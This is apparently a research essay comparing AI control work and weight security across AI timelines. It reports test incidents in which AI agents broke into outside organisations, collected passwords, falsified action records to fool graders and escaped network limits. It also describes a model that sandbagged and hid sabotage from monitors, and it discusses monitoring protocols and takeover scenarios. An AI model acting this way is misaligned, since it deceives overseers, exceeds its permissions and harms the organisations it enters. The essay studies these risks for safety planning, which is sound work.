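| Anthropic | Three organisations | A misconfigured test left access open | Anthropic reviewed past tests after OpenAI's disclosure |
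| AISI | A public software project and its maintainers | AISI allowed it | AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic |
| Google | Three companies | A test left access open by mistake | Irregular notified AI companies in late July, and the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story in September |

OpenAI's agents were the only ones in these four cases that had to defeat real barriers to get out. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. That seems fair for the models that believed they were in a simulation, but less so for Opus 4.7.

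### Finishing a task or seeking power

An agent that breaks rules to finish an exercise may have no reason to continue once the exercise is over. A power-seeking model would try to keep its access afterwards and hide it from its developer. The public accounts mostly describe the first kind of behaviour. AISI says its agents acted to solve the exercise, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. These agents did what they were asked in a way nobody wanted, which Schneier (2026) calls "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

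The Hugging Face attack is the hardest case to describe this way. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access and passwords for the group. Others ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions to fool the automatic grader, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small successful tests of this. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but people investigating an incident have to rely on the same records.

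Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she found all this much more alarming than she had expected. In her personal view, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within another six months. Such an operation could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while the company handed over more and more of its work. The agents could later seize power outside the company, once governments and armies depended on the same systems.

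One reader doubted that most of the ways an AI might take over would be available within six months, and another replied that Cotra probably meant only the first step, the hidden operation. A third suggested a simpler explanation than "rogue agency": an agent trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence whoever is grading it.

The simpler explanation fits the evidence well, but it doesn't remove the danger Cotra describes. On a task lasting weeks, keeping control of computers and switching off alarms might still help an agent that was pursuing only a high score. The developer would then lose control of those computers, whatever the agent's final goal. To distinguish such an agent from one planning to take power, investigators would need to know what it does when the task ends or a greater opportunity appears.

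Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. METR wants independent investigators to study that question and to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs. According to The Decoder, this could take weeks or months.

The incidents are also weak evidence about how common scheming is. Many of these agents wrote that they were acting outside their instructions and carried on. A model that was successfully pretending to be aligned would have behaved well in the same tests, so no one would have reported it.

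### What people have done

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in an espionage campaign. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. In May 2026, UPI reported that Google had found an attack on a previously unknown software flaw and believed hackers had used AI to develop the attack. The hackers had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google said it had never before identified a threat with evidence of AI development. Anthropic has also banned and reported accounts that used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

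In these cases, people misused models without copying them. Criminals also steal access to other people's models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec disguised as an unprotected AI model. It received more than 127,000 outside requests. One group sent it instructions for an agent that would plan and carry out break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without asking permission, while the model's owner paid for the computing. This is much less serious than stealing weights, because the owner can stop it by closing off access.

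Most of the reported copying of leading models is distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of it by Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Alper's Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. A joint congressional report, published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. These claims call for some caution because the accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Brundage's doubts about how much distillation contributed to DeepSeek's R1 also apply to broader claims.

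Few insider cases are public. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese firms. The case concerned designs and technical knowledge, not model weights. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, witnesses said decades of technology theft had strengthened China, while others cautioned against broad measures aimed at Chinese people and companies (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

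No one has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from any of today's leading closed models. Alper reports that few cases of stolen weights are known, although RAND knew in 2024 of a leading model that had leaked. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to report every known attempt by China or other hostile groups to get at their weights, which suggests that Congress did not have a complete list.

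### Which incidents become public

Models look like the main attackers in published incidents, but those incidents may leave out thefts by spies. A company that tests an agent keeps records of the agent's actions and can search them months later, as Anthropic did. Spies who copy weights try to leave no trace. A company that catches them may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and officials who know about a theft may classify the information. The House committee's report has a classified annex.

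Suppose someone thought, before checking the news, that there was a 30% chance that a state had already stolen a leading model's weights. If the public hears about one in five such thefts, the absence of news lowers that estimate only to about 26% (0.24 / 0.94). If the public hears about nine in ten, the estimate falls to about 4%. The lack of a confirmed theft should therefore reassure only people who think a theft would be hard to hide.

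Some model incidents stay hidden too. Google confirmed its May break-ins only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* found out. ETV Bharat reports that Google saw no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations that Claude had entered, and neither had noticed. An incident will go uncounted if the victim doesn't notice it and the developer doesn't look for it. Misuse of open models is probably undercounted as well, since anyone can run them on their own machines. Anthropic could ban the accounts linked to biological weapons only because its models run on a system it oversees.

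Even the best-documented incident has gaps. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues examined and could remove any non-public information from their report. They took no payment from OpenAI and say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they point out. To get through the records in six days, they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

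Tests also provoke behaviour that might be rare elsewhere. The testers assigned hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and switched off safeguards that protect the public versions. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. But the agents began leaving each other messages during training, when nobody was testing their hacking. A company that automates its AI research will have many capable agents working in internal settings like this.

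### Whether human attackers need more time

The LessWrong author was partly right. Models have broken into organisations without being told to, and no state is publicly known to have secretly changed the goals of a leading model. The author expected no such tampering because it takes expertise and practice. That reason is still plausible, though secrecy could also explain the lack of public cases. Anyone who expects automated AI research within a year or two has good reason to want working control measures now, starting with the tests themselves.

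Incidents so far fit less well with the idea that deliberate human attack becomes the main threat only as timelines lengthen. People are already distilling models, stealing access to them and using them for espionage. The author did expect early attempts at theft, so the disagreement is about how serious they are. The public is least likely to hear about the attempts that succeed in stealing weights.

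Attackers may also need less time than the author assumed, because AI can supply some of the expertise they lack. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its agents' abilities soon, and warns that people may then use them for deliberate attacks. In AISI's earlier tests, open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking. With the same lag, counted from July 2026, open models would match OpenAI's agents between November 2026 and February 2027. AI progress fast enough to make timelines short also gives human attackers better tools sooner. This applies more to break-ins than to hidden changes in a model's goals.

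A person could also cause harm through a company's own agents. At Hugging Face, agents acted on instructions from other agents without reliably checking whether anyone had authorised those instructions. An intruder who could post on the same message board might have been able to direct some of the agents, and so commit a form of sabotage without knowing how to retrain a model. This is an inference from how the agents treated each other, and none of the published incidents involved a person doing this.

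Many of the weaknesses the agents found would have been just as useful to a human attacker. Claude and Gemini broke in using basic techniques, and OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. Better security at the affected organisations would have stopped some of these break-ins. The 2026 incidents are therefore a reason to do ordinary security work as well as control work, even though models carried them out.

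Safeguards designed for one kind of attacker can also hinder the response to another. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open models instead.

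## What AI companies have in place and how fast it can improve

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic extended the monitoring of their own AI agents within weeks. Anthropic's preparations against the strongest state attackers are still mostly prototypes. So a month of work currently seems to improve control more visibly than it improves the highest levels of security. But gains in control may also lose their effect sooner, and AI labour will speed up some parts of security much more than others.

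### What companies promise about theft

Anthropic protects its most powerful models with a set of measures it calls ASL-3. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets, Anthropic says the goal is to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows companies' safety plans, points out that this excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and insiders who can request access to systems that handle the weights. It finds the second exception dubious because many employees probably fall under it, and an outsider can often hack an employee.

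That criticism predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy. In the older version, Anthropic said a later standard would protect weights from state-level attackers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version makes SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry, because Anthropic thinks it might fall behind if it acted alone. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but it also writes in the policy that its roadmap goals "are not hard commitments".

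The main security goal on Anthropic's roadmap is to complete most of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the examples it gives don't include the main security goal.

OpenAI ties its safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. AI Lab Watch found the security standard for High too vague to test, since OpenAI didn't say which attackers it should stop, and guessed that it meant SL2 or slightly better. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists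 stricter isolation and encrypted copies of the model among the new protections. AI Lab Watch's guess may therefore be out of date, but the list doesn't show which of RAND's five classes of attack the protections would stop.

Google DeepMind is the most explicit about security levels. According to AI Lab Watch, it recommends SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's abilities, with roughly SL4 once AI research happens mostly without human involvement. It presents these as recommendations for the industry and says its own adoption may depend on whether other companies adopt them too.

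AI Lab Watch considers SL3 or SL4 very inadequate for models that greatly speed up AI research, since a developer whose model was stolen would lose the lead it could have used to work on safety. It agrees that companies don't need SL5 yet, but conversations with security specialists left the impression that they would need at least a couple of years to reach it. It also thinks no company will adopt SL5 alone, because doing so would slow that company down and rivals can't check each other's security. It asks companies to state what security they would choose if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fall short of it. This would take companies almost no effort, and Anthropic's rewritten policy partly does it.

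AI companies have at least begun to coordinate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### A federal standard still in draft

In the summer of 2026, the American standards agency NIST published a first draft of security guidance for AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley Rein describes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, and NIST took comments until 25 September. Federal contracts have incorporated earlier NIST publications, so this one may eventually bind some companies.

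The draft covers access, management, computing and data storage. NIST left the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to a related initiative. These omitted areas are largely the parts of SL5 that take longest, so a company that waits for federal guidance will first receive guidance on the problems it could fix fastest.

Widely used security standards don't fully meet the needs of a site that trains frontier models, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation. Security at ordinary data centres concentrates on traffic that enters or leaves. In a training cluster, so much data moves between the machines themselves that common inspection tools may not keep up. Training software also saves regular checkpoints so that a run can restart after a fault, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. The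 think tank recommends adapting existing NIST controls to these conditions, which should be faster than writing a new standard.

### Watching the company's own agents

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its frontier models and frontier training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then required monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and for evaluations whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, monitoring covers all work with tools. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitoring covered every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

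Automatic detectors pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to either confirm that nothing is wrong or pause the activity. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that OpenAI can then halt a model's output within 35 seconds. A serious case could therefore run for about an hour, nearly all of it before staff decide to pause the activity. That is still far shorter than the 68 days OpenAI took to trace its agents' first messages.

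OpenAI estimates that monitoring models adds about 20% to the computing power they use. If the monitored models used 30% of a company's computers, monitoring would use another 6%. That is a lot of computing power, but a company can provide it without new buildings or new laws.

Anthropic staff had monitored internal coding agents for months but had reviewed only samples from most tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that the earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic now monitors most internal use of frontier agents. By January 2027, it wants central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious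 behaviour by both employees and models, so the project would serve both security and control.

Written policies may also leave gaps in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a safeguard against misuse didn't cover those chats for eleven months. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in August, in the same report that raised its estimate of the risk of a misalignment catastrophe from very low to low.

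In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of ability can bring unforeseen behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover training but not deployment.

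A safety case is more persuasive if someone outside the company can check it. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from the published report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

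### Why control has a limited life

Control depends on human or AI supervisors who can recognise harmful behaviour. As models become more capable, their work becomes harder to follow and they have more ways to avoid detection, so a monitor that was good enough last year may not be now.

OpenAI found signs of this in Astra. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of secret codes in its reasoning, and the results come mostly from tests in which people asked it to hide. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

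OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. Across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. A model that is harder to monitor would also draw fewer flags, so this alone doesn't show that Astra behaves better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) offers better evidence from tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of solving a very hard exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These tests measure what a model does, so the results don't depend on what it writes down. They are weaker evidence, though, if Astra often knows when someone is testing it, as the tests described earlier suggest.

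Models also don't always improve from one version to the next. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission.

The same monitoring can quickly become less protective as agents become more capable. In a hypothetical case, a misaligned agent has to take three harmful steps, and staff stop it if a monitor catches any one of them. If the monitor independently catches each step 90% of the time, the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a more capable agent reduces the catch rate to 50%, it succeeds one time in eight. If it also needs only one step, it succeeds half the time.

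As models improve, developers can use them to replace weaker monitors. This keeps control useful for as long as the monitors are capable enough and trustworthy. But OpenAI says that its monitoring can't replace good alignment as capabilities grow. Anthropic's pre-release checks hadn't revealed the misalignment behind its own incidents, and the company says that monitoring becomes harder as models advance. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on shared capability limits. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the test for crossing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

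Security software also becomes outdated as attackers find new flaws. A guarded building or a chip that keeps weights encrypted should last longer, because a cleverer attacker still has to get past a physical barrier. A year spent on slow security work may therefore provide longer-lasting protection than a year spent on monitors, if the work is finished in time.

### What changed within weeks in 2026

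Anthropic's largest effort began before the summer's incidents, after its security team decided in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, rotated some researchers into security and safeguards, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The teams reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights and customer data, and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

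Anthropic was creating training exercises faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. In April it stopped all changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the exercises then in use.

After the July incidents, both companies paused some of their work and restored most of it with new safeguards.

| Work paused | How long | What changed before it resumed |
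|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training exercises | Several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August | A detector suited to training |
| Anthropic's outside hacking tests | Resumed by 31 August | Rules for partners, including isolation and live monitoring |
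| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Tighter controls, no internet access during frontier training |

The last pause shows that a quick return to work doesn't prove the fixes were good. On 20 September, weeks after OpenAI had strengthened its research systems, a model in training got past its network restrictions and briefly reached the internet. METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities in October, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

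These months are good evidence that companies can improve both control and ordinary security quickly when the work needs only their own staff and software. Work on isolated networks was slower. In April, Anthropic planned to complete an initial study of them by 15 May, but it postponed the deadline to 30 September so the same people could work on broader hardening. It also said it doubted such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and an inventory of the controls it would need, and it expected to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, but it hadn't concentrated on the matching physical security. A company can in principle do quick and slow security work at the same time, but here the broader hardening took people away from the network study.

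A six-week delay is long enough to install a new monitor, but it is under 5% of the 30 months assumed earlier for SL5, the highest level of security. Slowing down would do little to help companies reach SL5 unless they accepted much longer pauses or started much sooner.

### AI labour on both sides

OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. In one measured example, Anthropic built an automated system to look for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared it with outside people competing for rewards. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while people had taken weeks to months. Anthropic finished the project nearly three months ahead of schedule.

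The same result is also worrying, because attackers benefit from finding weaknesses too, and only defenders then have to fix them. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI limits these abilities to selected testers at first and trains the public version to refuse requests for them. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around this training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined user may try again, but OpenAI can watch for repeated attempts as long as it runs the model on its own computers.

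Restricted access therefore gives defenders a head start, but it may last only 4 to 7 months, which is how far open models trailed closed ones in AISI's hacking tests. Suppose a new model immediately finds 600 serious flaws in a company's software, and engineers can install 100 tested fixes a month. They would finish in six months, which is soon enough if an open model takes seven months to catch up, but if it takes four, 200 flaws will still be there for anyone to find.

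In this example, the company needs to install fixes faster, and installing 150 a month would clear the list in four months. A model that finds flaws faster doesn't help much. AI can write and test many of the fixes, but it can do less about old equipment that is hard to update or a supplier that doesn't respond. AI labour probably favours defenders who control their own software and can change it quickly, as leading AI companies mostly can. It may favour the attackers when the defenders are hospitals or small firms.

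AI can do safety research as well. Anthropic reports encouraging results from an experiment in which Claude developed its own methods for reducing alignment failures. The failures were narrower than those in real products, and the researchers didn't test whether the gains survived long further training. They also rejected a method only if it damaged abilities they chose in advance, so some of the accepted methods may have done other damage. People still have to judge what counts as a good result, and Wentworth's worry about convincing but worthless research applies to that judgment.

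### Handing unfinished research to later systems

If AI will soon do much of this work, people have to decide what is worth starting themselves. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov argues for beginning research that AI can finish, partly because people would otherwise have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Even a hopelessly incomplete start would give them something to point the AI to. The argument assumes that AI systems will do useful research before things go badly wrong.

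Several replies to Nesov questioned who would give the instructions. One commenter thought AI researchers would pursue only the ideas that a company's leaders respected, so people should work on making their ideas credible. Another answered that outsiders could use public models themselves. A third expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate it. A fourth guessed that short timelines still cut the value of long-term research about tenfold, and worried that a mistaken start could mislead later systems.

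Applied to security, Nesov's argument implies that a later AI could finish a half-written security design or a half-tested program for running models without exposing their weights. It couldn't do much with a site that has no building permit, or with staff nobody has begun to vet. AI Lab Watch similarly suggests that companies should now do the security work that AI won't speed up much, along with whatever work will let AI take over the rest.

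Some control work has to happen before a company hands research over to AI models. If the company doesn't know whether a model is aligned, it needs monitoring and restrictions to trust the research that the model produces. Some security work also has to come first, because a misaligned model that rewrites the company's defences could weaken them. Better models may improve control later, but a company that leaves all control work to them has no independent check on the first models it relies on.

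### What one, three and ten years could deliver

The periods in the table start in late 2026. The table assumes that AI research isn't fully automated before the end of each period and that capabilities improve fairly steadily. A sudden acceleration would shorten the useful life of the control measures more than that of the other measures.

| Time available | Security work | Control work | Basis |
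|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Far fewer routes to the weights, better logs and isolation; about SL3 at a company that makes it a priority | Monitoring of nearly all internal agents, practised procedures for stopping them, basic safety cases | Anthropic's targets for January and July 2027 and OpenAI's current practice; the level reached is judgement |
| 3 years | The option of SL5 if the slow work starts now and government and suppliers help; otherwise perhaps SL4 | Safety cases that outsiders check, and stronger AI monitors; possibly too weak for the newest models | Thiergart and colleagues' aim of 2028 or 2029 for SL5; the rest is judgement |
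| 10 years | SL5 sites in regular use, with purpose-built chips and vetted staff, though attackers will also have improved | A backup for well-aligned systems and a main defence for weaker ones; little protection against a model far beyond its supervisors | Judgement |

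## Comparing expected value across short and long timelines

Because nobody knows how much time is left, a funder has to judge security work and control work across several possible timelines at once. One method multiplies three quantities for each timeline and adds up the results:

expected value = sum over timelines of (probability of the timeline × gain in safety × value of the future if safe)

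The gain in safety is how many percentage points the work adds to the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe if a given timeline is correct. The value of the future accounts for what could still go wrong afterwards, such as a dictatorship or a war. The leverage of the work is the product of these two. Oscar Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to how likely each timeline is than to how much good they could do on it.

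### Forecasts and the milestones they date

The most alarming recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones, which is close to the full automation of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at a little below 50%.

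The update relies heavily on a METR report published five days earlier. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was running at very roughly twice its historical rate, mostly because AI models were helping. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed the most important evidence as proprietary.

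Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds much slower progress in data that OpenAI and Google have released about real work inside those companies. From June to October, the length of research task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, so the two findings may not conflict, but they make it hard to say how fast the industry is progressing.

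Forecasts have also changed quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. The November update moved Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model because changing one of its 33 parameters could shift the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In August, the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates.

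Others expect longer timelines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and cites Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, whose median for when remote work will be automated is 2045. Ord also notes that the average AGI forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. *Timelines to what?*, an essay on choosing careers in AI policy, gives approximate odds based on the views of Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

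| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Halstead, in the AI Futures Project's August update | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 |
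| Greenblatt, in *Timelines to what?* | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Erdil, cited by Ord | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

The 2027 and 2045 dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. An AI could run a research laboratory well before companies had automated every job that people do from home.

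### What a safe future is worth on each timeline

In Forethought's note on leverage, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill argue that people often neglect the last quantity in the formula. They estimate it for each of the note's three dates.

In their 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely reaches automation first, and better software drives most of the rapid progress that follows. The world still looks much as it does now, with no binding treaties on advanced AI and no major American government investment in AI safety. In the 2035 scenario, society has had years to get used to AI at today's level or above. The leader is probably still American, though it may be a different company or a government project. In the 2045 scenario, China is about as likely to lead as the United States. Progress after automation is probably slower, which would leave more time to use AI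 systems of roughly human ability for safety work.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them. The table gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second. Every estimate assumes that people have avoided an AI takeover and the problems in the rows above it.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power, with fewer than 20 people controlling almost everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
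| Avoiding other global catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and great-power war | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Having enough people in power with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding serious failures in how people examine their values and combine them with other people's | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| All four, as the note lists them | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

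The products are rough estimates of the chance of a future close to the best possible one. MacAskill's are far lower than Taylor's, mainly because he is much more pessimistic about values, but their ratios between the two dates differ less. By Taylor's estimates, a safe future is worth 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 times as much on the 2035 timeline as on the 2027 one. By MacAskill's, it is worth 0.068 / 0.044 = 1.54 times as much. If the two timelines were equally likely, someone should therefore prepare for 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of an AI takeover at least 1.29 times as much on that timeline as on the 2035 one by Taylor's estimates, or 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's.

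The middle date comes out best because one danger shrinks as timelines lengthen while another grows. Taylor thinks that if the United States gains a decisive advantage over every other country, the risk of a coup there is about 22% on the 2027 timeline and 7% on the 2045 one. But she thinks the chance that China gains such an advantage rises from 10% to 50% over the same range, and that about half of those cases would end in extreme concentration of power.

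According to the note, a safe future is worth 1.93 times as much on the 2035 timeline as on the 2045 one by Taylor's estimates, and 1.58 times as much by MacAskill's. Taylor's ratio appears to contain an error, because her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would make the ratio about 1.75.

Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in any of these figures, some of which they call "illegible guesses". They had expected the longest timelines to rank first. After doing the exercise, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have ranked the shortest timeline first. They consider the ratios less important than the general point that the value of the future varies with the date.

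Their advice depends on what someone has to offer. They find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately should focus on short timelines. Skilled people would be scarce if timelines are short, and the extra reduction in risk could outweigh the lower value of the future in those scenarios. They think funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well before the end of 2027. Later, there would be more organisations and trained staff to fund, and money might also pay for AI researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the number of human researchers.

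Funders might also have more money by then. The effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow to about 2 to 6 times their size between 2027 and 2035. Taylor and MacAskill warn, however, that a movement can also shrink or lose its direction.

For people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover, such as preventing coups, the note tentatively recommends focusing on longer timelines such as 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid takeover in those scenarios. Control work mainly reduces the risk of takeover. Security work also affects who ends up with powerful AI, so it can change both the risk of takeover and how good the future is without one.

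### A comparison with invented numbers

The formula from the argument about theft, c × [s + (1 − s)k], can be used to calculate the gains in safety. Suppose k, the chance that a stolen copy causes no catastrophe, is 0.3. AI research is fully automated around the end of 2028 on the short timeline and around 2035 on the long one. A funder can put the same amount of effort into either control or security.

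| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the weights stay safe (s) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance that control holds (c) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of safety without the extra effort | 25.5% | 52% |
| What the effort adds to c if spent on control | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| What the effort adds to s if spent on security | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gain in safety from control | 3.06 points | 1.30 points |
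| Gain in safety from security | 0.70 points | 3.36 points |

These inputs assume that control work helps more on the short timeline because companies can put it in place quickly, and that security work helps more on the long one because there is time to finish its slow parts. On the short timeline, the bracket equals 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, so adding 0.06 to c raises the chance of safety by 0.06 × 0.51, or 3.06 percentage points. Adding 0.02 to s raises it by 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.02, or 0.70 percentage points.

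Control work is therefore ahead of security work by 2.36 points on the short timeline and behind by 2.06 on the long one. If p is the probability of the short timeline, they have equal expected value when 2.36p = 2.06(1 − p), which gives a p of about 47%. Control work is the better choice if p is higher than that.

If a safe future is worth 1.3 times as much on the long timeline, close to Taylor's ratio, the 2.06 becomes 2.68 and the break-even probability rises to 53%. With MacAskill's ratio of 1.54, it rises to 57%. These adjustments raise the break-even probability by 6 to 10 percentage points, which is less than forecasters disagree about the date.

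The forecast by Lifland and colleagues probably puts the chance of a short timeline above all three thresholds, so someone who accepted it and these inputs would choose control. Greenblatt's 25% chance by September 2028 is well below the thresholds, and Ord gives only about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. Someone who accepted either of those forecasts would choose security.

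### Which inputs decide the ranking

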